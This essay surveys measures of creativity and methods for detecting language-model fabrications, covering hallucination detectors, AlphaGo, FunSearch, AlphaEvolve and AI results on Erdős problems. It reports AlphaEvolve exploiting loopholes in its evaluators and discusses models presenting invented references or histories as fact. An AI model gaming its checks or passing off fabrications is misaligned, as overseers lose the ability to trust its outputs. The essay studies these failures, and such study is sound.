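Schmidhuber counts both random letters and a dark room as boring. A thousand random letters take about 4,700 bits to encode, because each takes $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$, and no amount of study reduces this. A dark room takes almost no bits, and an observer soon has nothing more to learn about it.

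Colton's program HR found that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square, and learning this theorem is an example of compression progress. The list of these numbers begins 1, 9, 225, 441, 625. Someone who learns the theorem can store the square roots instead (1, 3, 15, 21, 25), which takes about half as many digits once the numbers are large. Schmidhuber's own example is the law of gravity, a short formula that shortens the description of many falling objects.

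Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove that random noise can't keep yielding this kind of reward. A model's average loss on a random source can't fall below the source's entropy, so its total progress can't exceed its initial loss minus that entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so a model that starts with a loss of 1.5 bits per toss can improve by at most 0.5 bits.

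Measuring progress is harder in practice. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for each one-step fall in its error finished with an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random, because chance fluctuations in the noisy parts of its world looked like learning. Mittal and Gupta's progress-based learner spent 22% of its training on noise, compared with 50% for one rewarded for errors. But a learner choosing its material at random would have spent 25%, so the improvement over chance was small.

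### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

HR's theorem is a puzzle for this approach. The definition of a refactorable number already determines the whole list of such numbers, and a short program can compute it. An observer with unlimited computing power could run that program and would save nothing by learning the theorem.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from puzzles like this one. Classical measures of information imply that mathematicians add essentially nothing when they reason from axioms, although they obviously learn something. The researchers' solution is to limit the observer's computing time to $T$. Among the programs that run within this limit, they pick the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

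$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term *epiplexity*, which measures structure, and the second *time-bounded entropy*, which measures randomness. Random letters have almost no epiplexity because a very short program ("every letter is equally likely") describes them as well as any program can.

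Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a secret seed into a long string, is nearly all randomness to an observer who doesn't have the seed. The string has a simple origin, but the observer can't find it in a reasonable time. Any other pattern that takes too long to find would also count as noise. They stress that epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, does not show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. Epiplexity is also a property of a random source or a whole dataset, so it can't be used directly to assess a single output.

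### Unpredictable, but less so with study

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build novelty and learnability into one definition. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, and an observer studies the first $t$ of them and then tries to predict artefact number $T$. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if it meets two conditions:

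- *Novelty*: for every $t$ and every $T > t$, there is a later artefact $T' > T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$. However much the observer has studied, something harder to predict is still to come.
- *Learnability*: whenever $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$. Studying more of the history makes any given later artefact easier to predict.

Their informal example is a student reading a research laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics finds Maxwell's equations surprising and quantum mechanics even more so, but reading the earlier work makes the later work easier to anticipate.

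Television static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels stays novel but fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

### Making the improbable probable

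In *Improbable Creativity*, Dorin and Korb (2009) define creativity by the method that produces an output. They call a method a *framework* if it generates patterns with some element of chance, as a style of painting or a computer program might. Creativity, by their definition, means introducing and using a new framework that makes fairly likely certain patterns that earlier frameworks made less likely. If the old ways of designing chairs produce a certain kind of chair once in a million designs, and a new way produces it once in ten, the new way makes it 100,000 times as likely.

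Dorin and Korb deliberately leave value out of their criterion for creativity. People long undervalued women's contributions to art and science, and Dorin and Korb think it would be perverse to conclude that the work was less creative. They also hold that one can't judge the creativity of a single object without knowing the framework behind it and the alternatives.

*Creativity Refined* (Dorin and Korb, 2012) discusses monkeys who type at random and happen to produce an original sonnet. It argues that the monkeys are not creative, because many existing methods had the same minute chance of producing the sonnet. This argument works only because random typing is nothing new. Human writers almost never produce a page of gibberish, so the first machine to type at random made probable something that had been improbable, which was creative by the letter of the definition. Dorin and Korb could reply,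 as they say of Racter, a program that put random words into sentence templates, that the novelty of such programs soon runs out. That is true, but their definition compares probabilities and does not include how long the novelty lasts.

### Four outputs compared

Consider how the three criteria treat four outputs:

- a page of random characters;
- a copy of Pythagoras' theorem;
- a new and correct theorem, such as HR's would be to a reader who hasn't met it;
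- a chronicle of an island kingdom that never existed, which a model presents as real history. In the chronicle, every third harvest fails and each failure brings down the king, through sixty reigns and without a contradiction.

Hughes and colleagues' definition covers sequences, so the table asks whether a source that kept producing outputs of each kind could satisfy it.

| Output | Compression progress | Open-endedness | Dorin and Korb |
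|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | None, since study doesn't shorten them | No, because later pages are no harder to predict | No, because random typing is an old method |
| Copied theorem | None for a reader who knows it | No, because the copies soon become predictable | No, because copying already makes it probable |
| New correct theorem | Yes, if it simplifies what the reader has seen | Yes, if later theorems build on earlier ones and keep surprising | Yes, if a new method makes such theorems more likely |
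| Invented history | Yes, once the reader notices the pattern of harvests and kings | Yes, if later volumes keep surprising but earlier ones help to predict them | Yes, if a new method makes such histories more likely |

All three criteria exclude the random characters and the copy. But they separate structure from noise, and false claims can be as structured as true ones, so the criteria can admit the invented history for the same reasons as the theorem.

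Criteria based on learnable structure can also exclude truths. A real reference is largely an arbitrary fact, and knowing that a particular person published a particular paper in 2019 hardly helps a reader compress anything else. An invented reference in the same format offers just as little to learn, so both score near zero on compression progress.

### Whether other evidence exposes a coherent falsehood

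A defender of compression progress could reply that the observer has to compress everything it has seen, including other records. If the chronicle contradicts them, the observer needs extra bits to describe the conflict. This helps when the observer has such records. Even then, the observer only has to predict what the records contain, and it can do this without working out which are true.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training filters out consistent errors. He trained small language models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one dataset the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. He then compared the probability each model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong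 solutions his error generator could produce. A model that just reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors followed consistent false rules, this fell to 49%, so the model was no more likely to give the correct solution than the false one. With consistent rules, the figure also stayed close to 50% in larger models, up to about 3 billion parameters.

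Similarly, Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on both versions preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. It lost slightly to the correct answer, which was preferred 56% of the time, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. He also withdrew his earlier claim that compression causes the preference for correct answers, because two experiments designed to show it turned out to measure something else. The results are therefore evidence about what models prefer after training on text, whatever the mechanism.

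### Dependence on the observer

The result of applying each of these criteria depends on the observer. The digits of $\pi$ look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program computes them all. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, a student of engineering finds them both new and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight finds nothing new in them. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives a banking example in which a risk model can learn a great deal from simulated market crises. If the model also receives the simulator's code, there can be far less structure left to learn from those crises.

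The defenders accept this dependence and think it does little harm. Schmidhuber argues that any objective theory of good art must include the observer as a parameter. People who have studied the principles of Schönberg's twelve-tone music, for example, tend to appreciate it more than those who haven't. Dorin and Korb similarly recommend stating which earlier frameworks are used for comparison.

Hughes and colleagues reply that once we fix an observer, open-endedness becomes an objective property that we can measure, for instance by testing how well people predict a system's next artefact. They also suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions all approach those of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data, but they leave this as an open question. No computer can carry out this method exactly, so such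 agreement would be hard to establish in practice.

These replies seem adequate for a theory of what is interesting, which may well differ between a mouse and an engineer, but they don't help determine what is true. Whether the determinant of Alpöge's map is constant doesn't depend on who reads the proof. Two observers could also agree completely about the structure of the chronicle and both wrongly believe that the kingdom had existed.

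A method that Mittal and Gupta designed for a different purpose could bring in the world outside the text. They score a learner's progress on a fixed set of test data that it can neither choose nor inspect. In their experiments, learners scored on data they had selected themselves appeared to make about 40 times as much progress as they had. A reader of the chronicle would likewise get much better at predicting the chronicle, but probably no better at predicting genuine documents from an archive. The chronicle would therefore get no credit if such documents were the test set. But neither would a true account of events that the archive doesn't cover, and somebody would first have to establish that the documents were genuine.

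## Whether the model's own uncertainty marks its fabrications

An invented reference can look just like a real one, but the model's uncertainty may differ when it generates them. Its probability should concentrate on the right title if many training documents mention the paper, and spread over many plausible titles if none do. Several methods try to detect fabrications by measuring this spread.

### Asking the same question again

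Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, because the training data mention him so often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model will probably pick a wrong one, and a different one each time. One version of their method works as follows:

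1. Generate the answer that needs checking.
2. Ask the same question again many times (they used 20), with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
3. For each sentence of the original answer, ask a language model whether each of the new answers supports it.
4. Score the sentence by the share of new answers that do not support it.

If 18 of the 20 answers fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.9. The premise is that a statement found in no other sample is probably a hallucination. Manakul and colleagues tested this on short biographies by GPT-3, in which 73% of the sentences contained errors. At that error rate, a statement found in no other sample was probably false anyway, so the premise may hold less well for a model that is usually right.

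### Entropy over meanings

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compare answers by meaning, because two answers can differ in wording and still agree. They look for *confabulations*, their term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

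Their method samples several answers, usually ten, and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. It then calculates the *semantic entropy* from the probability $P(c)$ of each cluster $c$:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c) \ln P(c)$$

In the simplest version, $P(c)$ is the share of answers in the cluster. Suppose that six of the ten answers say KRAS G12C in various wordings, three say KRAS G12D, and one names some other protein. Then

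$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if all ten disagreed. Without the clustering, ten different wordings of the same answer would also give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy ranked a right and a wrong answer correctly 79% of the time (the AUROC, for which guessing would score 50%), compared with 69% for an entropy based on wording. The method sometimes wrongly counts answers as different in meaning, as it did when a model asked when a television service began gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others.

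### Reading the network's activations

A third approach uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict from these activations whether an answer is true. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to estimate semantic entropy without sampling ten answers each time.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

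In Google's Gemma 2 models, one feature was active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only for unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown. Amplifying the "unknown" feature in the smaller model made it refuse nearly every question, while amplifying the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown instead of refusing. A separate feature in a related model predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 73%.

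### Detection rates in recent tests

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. It mainly uses four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current systems. The table gives the AUROC for four of the methods, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Question answering | Mathematics | Scientific reasoning | Code |
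|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples (one version of SelfCheckGPT) | 67% | 72% | 53% | 58% |
| Semantic entropy | 62% | 56% | 59% | 61% |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 78% | 78% | 74% | 67% |
| Confidence that the model states | 64% | 59% | 56% | 57% |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in 2024, though Li and colleagues used different models and tasks and only five samples. Even these weak results may be somewhat too high. None of the more than 500 figures they report for the four models is below 50%, although many are barely above it. Some should have fallen below 50% by chance, so they may have reversed scores that pointed the wrong way.

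The probe did best in every column, but it had learned from labelled answers in the same dataset. Detectors generally need labelled errors, according to the theorem by Karbasi and colleagues, but those errors may not help with a different kind of question. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports this problem and recommends training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier based on activations did worse on datasets it had not learned from. This is a serious drawback for judging discoveries, which are unlikely to resemble the training questions.

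The labels used in such tests can be wrong, because a true statement can count as a hallucination if the reference answer doesn't support it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers and found that automatic labels agreed with the human labels much less than two people agreed with each other. When methods relied strictly on the reference, their errors were mostly correct answers labeled as hallucinations. Telling an AI judge to look for false claims instead of unsupported ones usually helped. A detector scored against the stricter labels would be penalized for accepting a true statement that the reference omitted.

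### A correct answer that appears only once

A model may rarely produce a given original answer. If the answer appears in only one of 20 samples, SelfCheckGPT gives it the same score as a falsehood that also appears only once. Semantic entropy can't separate the two either, because it gives a single value for all the answers to a question. In the sotorasib example, the right answer and both wrong ones share a value of 0.90.

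Some questions have many correct answers. Any invertible linear change of coordinates turns Alpöge's map into another counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ten samples could therefore contain ten different correct maps, and a method that counted each as a separate meaning would give the highest possible entropy.

Some detectors treat unusual content as suspect. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* scores an answer by how rare its words are among the sampled answers, on the assumption that hallucinated content looks unusual beside typical responses. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) compares hallucination detection to spotting inputs from outside the training distribution. For images, the filter by Aithal and colleagues discards those for which the model's predictions have not stabilized. All of these methods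 could remove original work along with errors.

No study seems to measure how many correct and original answers an uncertainty filter discards on research or creative tasks. Banerjee and colleagues measured how three methods of reducing hallucination affect creativity, but none of those methods uses uncertainty to filter answers.

The nearest evidence comes from competition mathematics. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 problems to three open reasoning models, sampled 16 answers to each, and took the most common one. This majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, but the correct answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7%, so a wrong answer beat a correct one in 9.3% of cases. These problems have known answers, so the outvoted solutions would not count as discoveries, but a majority vote would also reject an original solution that was rare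 among the samples.

More samples don't solve this. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right one falls towards zero as the number of samples grows. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The correct answer has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 99% chance in 100, but the vote becomes more likely to choose a wrong answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting with *best-of-N* selection, which benefits from any chance of producing the correct answer. But best-of-N needs some way to recognise that answer.

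The little evidence available suggests that filtering out uncertain text would not improve stories. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that, across 28 models and three datasets, more uncertainty tended to go with slightly better writing. The correlations were consistent but tiny, averaging between 0.07 and 0.11. In some cases quality rose with uncertainty only up to a point, and most models trained to follow instructions were below that point. The quality scores came from another model, trained on experts' preferences, and did not measure originality separately.

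### The same fabrication every time

A model can also repeat a falsehood in every sample. If ten answers all cite the same non-existent paper, their semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if they all cited the same real one. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation, and say their method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or makes the same reasoning mistake each time.

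Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one way a model can come to invent an answer instead of declining to give one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress them, which lets the model answer. But a name can be familiar even if the model has learned nothing about the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it said that it could not name one with confidence. Topaz observed that invented references often carry the names of real experts, so this mechanism may be especially likely to fail to prevent them.

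Agreement between different models is a stronger test, but in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a few of the citations that passed it were still wrong.

When the majority vote was wrong on one of Ma and Zhang's problems and the same model tried eight more times, the new answers usually disagreed with each other. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning of error on these problems, though it could not identify the right answer.

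### Unknown to the model or unknown to everyone

The same measured uncertainty can have quite different causes. Suppose that a model's ten answers split six, three and one on each of these requests:

- the title of a paper that a particular researcher published in 2019;
- in June 2026, a verdict on whether the Jacobian conjecture holds in three dimensions;
- a name for a bookshop in a short story.

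The semantic entropy is 0.90 for the title, the conjecture and the bookshop's name, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Somebody has recorded the title, and a search could find it. Nobody had settled the conjecture, so a search could show only that it was open. The bookshop has no correct name, and varied answers are welcome.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not separate uncertainty caused by limited information from uncertainty in the data themselves. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) tries to separate the two for creative writing by collecting several people's responses to the same prompt and using the variation among them to indicate how much variety the task allows. This is a sensible standard for stories, but for an open problem the variation shows only that people disagree.

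Internal features may not separate these cases either. The feature that Ferrando and colleagues used to predict wrong answers also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or unsettled matters, including a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Features for known names are more specific, but they indicate whether the model can recall facts about something, so they are of little use for judging a mathematical object that nobody has described before.

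These signals are therefore better suited to deciding what to do next with an output than whether to delete it. High uncertainty is a reason to search for a cited reference, or to label an answer to an open problem as a conjecture. If a filter had deleted Alpöge's map, the result would have been lost, whereas a label would have done almost no harm, because people checked the map anyway. Labels based on these signals could also keep a model from marking every sentence as a guess, although with present detection rates they would often be on the wrong claims.

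*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state their confidence. It rewards correct answers and applies a penalty based on the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward and penalty count equally, a model with a chance $p$ of being right does best by stating exactly $p$, and its average reward is then $p^2$. A safe answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.81 on average, and a bold one with a 10% chance earns 0.01. With a reward for correctness alone, they would earn 0.9 and 0.1. The training encourages the model to state its confidence honestly, but it also gives the model a stronger reason to choose safe answers when it can.

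Having the same model think further seems to be a poor substitute for outside evidence. In Ma and Zhang's tests, eight more attempts by the same model rarely changed the vote. They also had each model write eight programs to solve the problem, and switched to a different answer if at least six of the programs returned it. This corrected about 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. However, they did not isolate the effect of running the programs, and a program can run without errors while solving the wrong problem.

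## Games and mathematics, where an output can be checked

In board games and mathematics, a computation can often determine whether a strange output is good, so evidence from outside the model is unusually easy to get. A computer can therefore supply many of the labelled errors that Karbasi and colleagues' detector needs.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. By the usual standards, playing so far from the edge this early gives the opponent too much territory along the side. One commentator on the English broadcast said he had thought it was a mistake, and the other, a professional of the highest rank, called it very strange. AlphaGo won the game, and many Go players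 came to admire the move.

AlphaGo's *policy network* learned to predict strong human players' moves from records of their games. According to DeepMind, the program estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. Its *value network* estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a search used both networks to explore many possible continuations. The search chose move 37 despite its low probability, whereas a program that only imitated its examples would almost never have played it.

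In the fourth game, Lee made an equally improbable move, move 78, and AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, reported at the time that the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several more moves that baffled the commentators, but this time the moves were bad, and it lost.

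The same program therefore produced both kinds of strange move, and the commentators' surprise was no way to tell them apart. The program's own estimate did not always help either, because it was wrong for several moves. The final score of a game is reliable, but it is weak evidence about any single move, because a player can win despite a poor one. A better test is to analyse the position with a stronger program.

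### Brilliant moves and blunders in chess

Chess researchers have used this idea to measure what makes a move seem brilliant. A chess program, or *engine*, looks ahead through possible replies and scores the resulting positions, usually in units of one pawn. A shallow search looks only a few moves ahead. Suppose that an engine gives four moves these scores:

| Move | Shallow search | Deep search | Verdict |
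|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a rook and forces a win 12 moves later | −5 | +6 | Brilliant |
| Gives up a rook for nothing | −5 | −5 | Blunder |
| Recaptures a piece | +1 | +1 | Ordinary |
| Takes a pawn and falls into a trap | +1 | −4 | Blunder |

The shallow search doesn't distinguish the two rook sacrifices, but the deep search scores them 11 points apart. The deep score measures value, and the gap between a move's shallow and deep scores measures something like surprise, which Boden also requires of a creative idea.

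Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, trained a classifier to recognise moves that people had called brilliant. It was 79% accurate on a set where guessing would have scored 50%. Among moves that a strong engine rated equally, it was more likely to label as brilliant those that a weaker engine rated lower. Brilliance in this sense depends on the observer, as the measures of learnable structure do, because a player who saw the win at once would not find it surprising.

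In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used chess engines to train a generator, rewarding it for positions with a single solution that a deep search finds and a shallow one misses. This raised the share of counter-intuitive puzzles from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the collection of existing puzzles. They also rewarded variety and realism, since a generator could otherwise get high rewards by repeating one trick. An engine can confirm that a puzzle's solution works, but they still asked human experts whether the puzzles were creative and enjoyable.

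### Searching for programs

Mathematicians can use the same combination of generator and checker when a solution is hard to find but easy to score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) introduced such a system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It works as follows:

1. A person writes an *evaluator*, a program that scores any proposed solution, and a simple first program that produces solutions.
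2. The system picks a few of the best programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new program that tries to improve on them.
4. The system runs the new program and scores what it produces. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid solutions, and keeps the others for later prompts.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which can be described using the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values each, which gives $3^4 = 81$ cards. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such triple, and the largest possible one has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

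Finding the 512-card collection took on the order of a million programs, but checking it is easy. Any two cards determine the third that would complete a set, so a computer only has to look at $512 \times 511/2 = 130{,}816$ pairs and confirm that the third card is never in the collection. The many useless programs that the language model also wrote don't matter, because the evaluator rejected them.

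FunSearch and Ventura's imaginary program RASTER both guarantee the quality of their output through a comparison at the end. Unlike RASTER, which starts again after each failure, FunSearch builds on its best attempts, so it needs a score that rises gradually. A cap set of 490 cards is a useful step towards one of 512, but a proof with a gap in it has no comparable score.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) extends the method from short functions to whole programs. It found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The previous record of 49 came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Anyone can check the new procedure by expanding its formulas and comparing all 16 entries of the product with the standard definition. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the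 time and beat it about 20%.

These systems are only as reliable as their evaluators. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it exploited loopholes. For example, if an evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing it at a finite number of points, the search could find a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. A long search makes such failures likely because it keeps whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because of the evaluator's mistakes.

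### Erdős's problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more. The model had found existing papers with the solutions, and Bloom said "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. The solutions were correct, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake.

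Three months later, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published a more careful study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They gave a system built on Google's Gemini 700 problems that were listed as open. An AI verifier screened its answers, and mathematicians then graded those that passed.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
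| Answers that the AI verifier passed | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could clearly grade | 200 | 29% |
| Correct on some reading of the problem | 63 | 9% |
| Correct on the intended reading | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 200 answers that the AI verifier passed, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but did not address the problem Erdős intended, often because its imprecise wording allowed an easy solution. Mathematicians had already solved eight of the remaining 13. Feng, Trinh and colleagues think these problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing a source.

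The last two stages require different kinds of checking from the earlier ones. Someone has to work out what Erdős meant, which requires understanding why he asked the question, and someone has to search the literature, which is difficult, to decide whether an answer is new.

More recent models have also settled harder problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about *unit distances*, the pairs among $n$ points in the plane that are exactly one unit apart. He thought the maximum number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than $n$, with an upper bound of $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the model constructed arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many values of $n$. Checking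 this result requires a proof that covers the whole infinite family, whereas people checked Alpöge's map by recomputing a single example.

### The arithmetic of filtering

The AI verifier in the Gemini study let through many more wrong answers than right ones. This can happen even with a fairly accurate checker if good answers are rare. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are good, and a checker passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 18 good candidates and 49 bad ones pass, so only 27% of the 67 that pass are good.

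In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates is good, and the checker passes a share $s$ of the good ones and a share $f$ of the bad ones, then

$$\text{share of survivors that are good} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change | Good survivors | Bad survivors | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| The checker passes every good candidate | 20 | 49 | 29% |
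| The generator produces 200 good candidates in 1,000 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| The checker passes 0.1% of bad candidates | 18 | about 1 | 95% |

A second, equally accurate check would leave about 16 good candidates and two or three bad ones, raising the share of good ones to 87%, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. But if the second checker is the same model with a different prompt, it may accept the same bad arguments, in which case the share hardly changes.

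The yield, or share of candidates that survive checking, is 6.7% in the first row, although only 2% of the candidates are good. A high yield can therefore mean that the generator is good or that the checker passes many bad candidates. This matters when comparing mathematics with laboratory work, where tests are slower and have error rates of their own.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of the most expensive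 version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

The model therefore produced a result for about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented 63% of these 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of all those attempted. For another 27%, the model had solved special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest to check.

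OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on the same construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and *proof assistant* for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of mathematics that Lean has already verified. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing it looks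 to a human reader. In the formula above, $f$ is therefore practically zero, provided the theorem stated in the code is the one people care about.

About 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. This is consistent with Lean catching errors, but it is weak evidence by itself because all three withdrawals go back to one mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code.

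The figures also don't show what happened with the other 3,600 or so problems. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that nobody outside the company knew the failure rate or whether the model had used Lean while looking for proofs. OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried, which it hadn't done in August, when Willison (2026) noted that it published solutions to ten problems without saying how many attempts had failed. But where no result was published, the model could have given up or written a false proof that somebody caught. If it wrote thousands of false proofs, even a good screen for the papers without Lean code would probably have let some through. Those papers are much more likely to be correct if the model usually admitted failure.

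### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, and people still have to check whether that statement is the one they meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbf{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it because it is false. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, since it may have a valid proof. The 50 correct but pointless answers to Erdős's problems had the same fault, though they were written in ordinary language.

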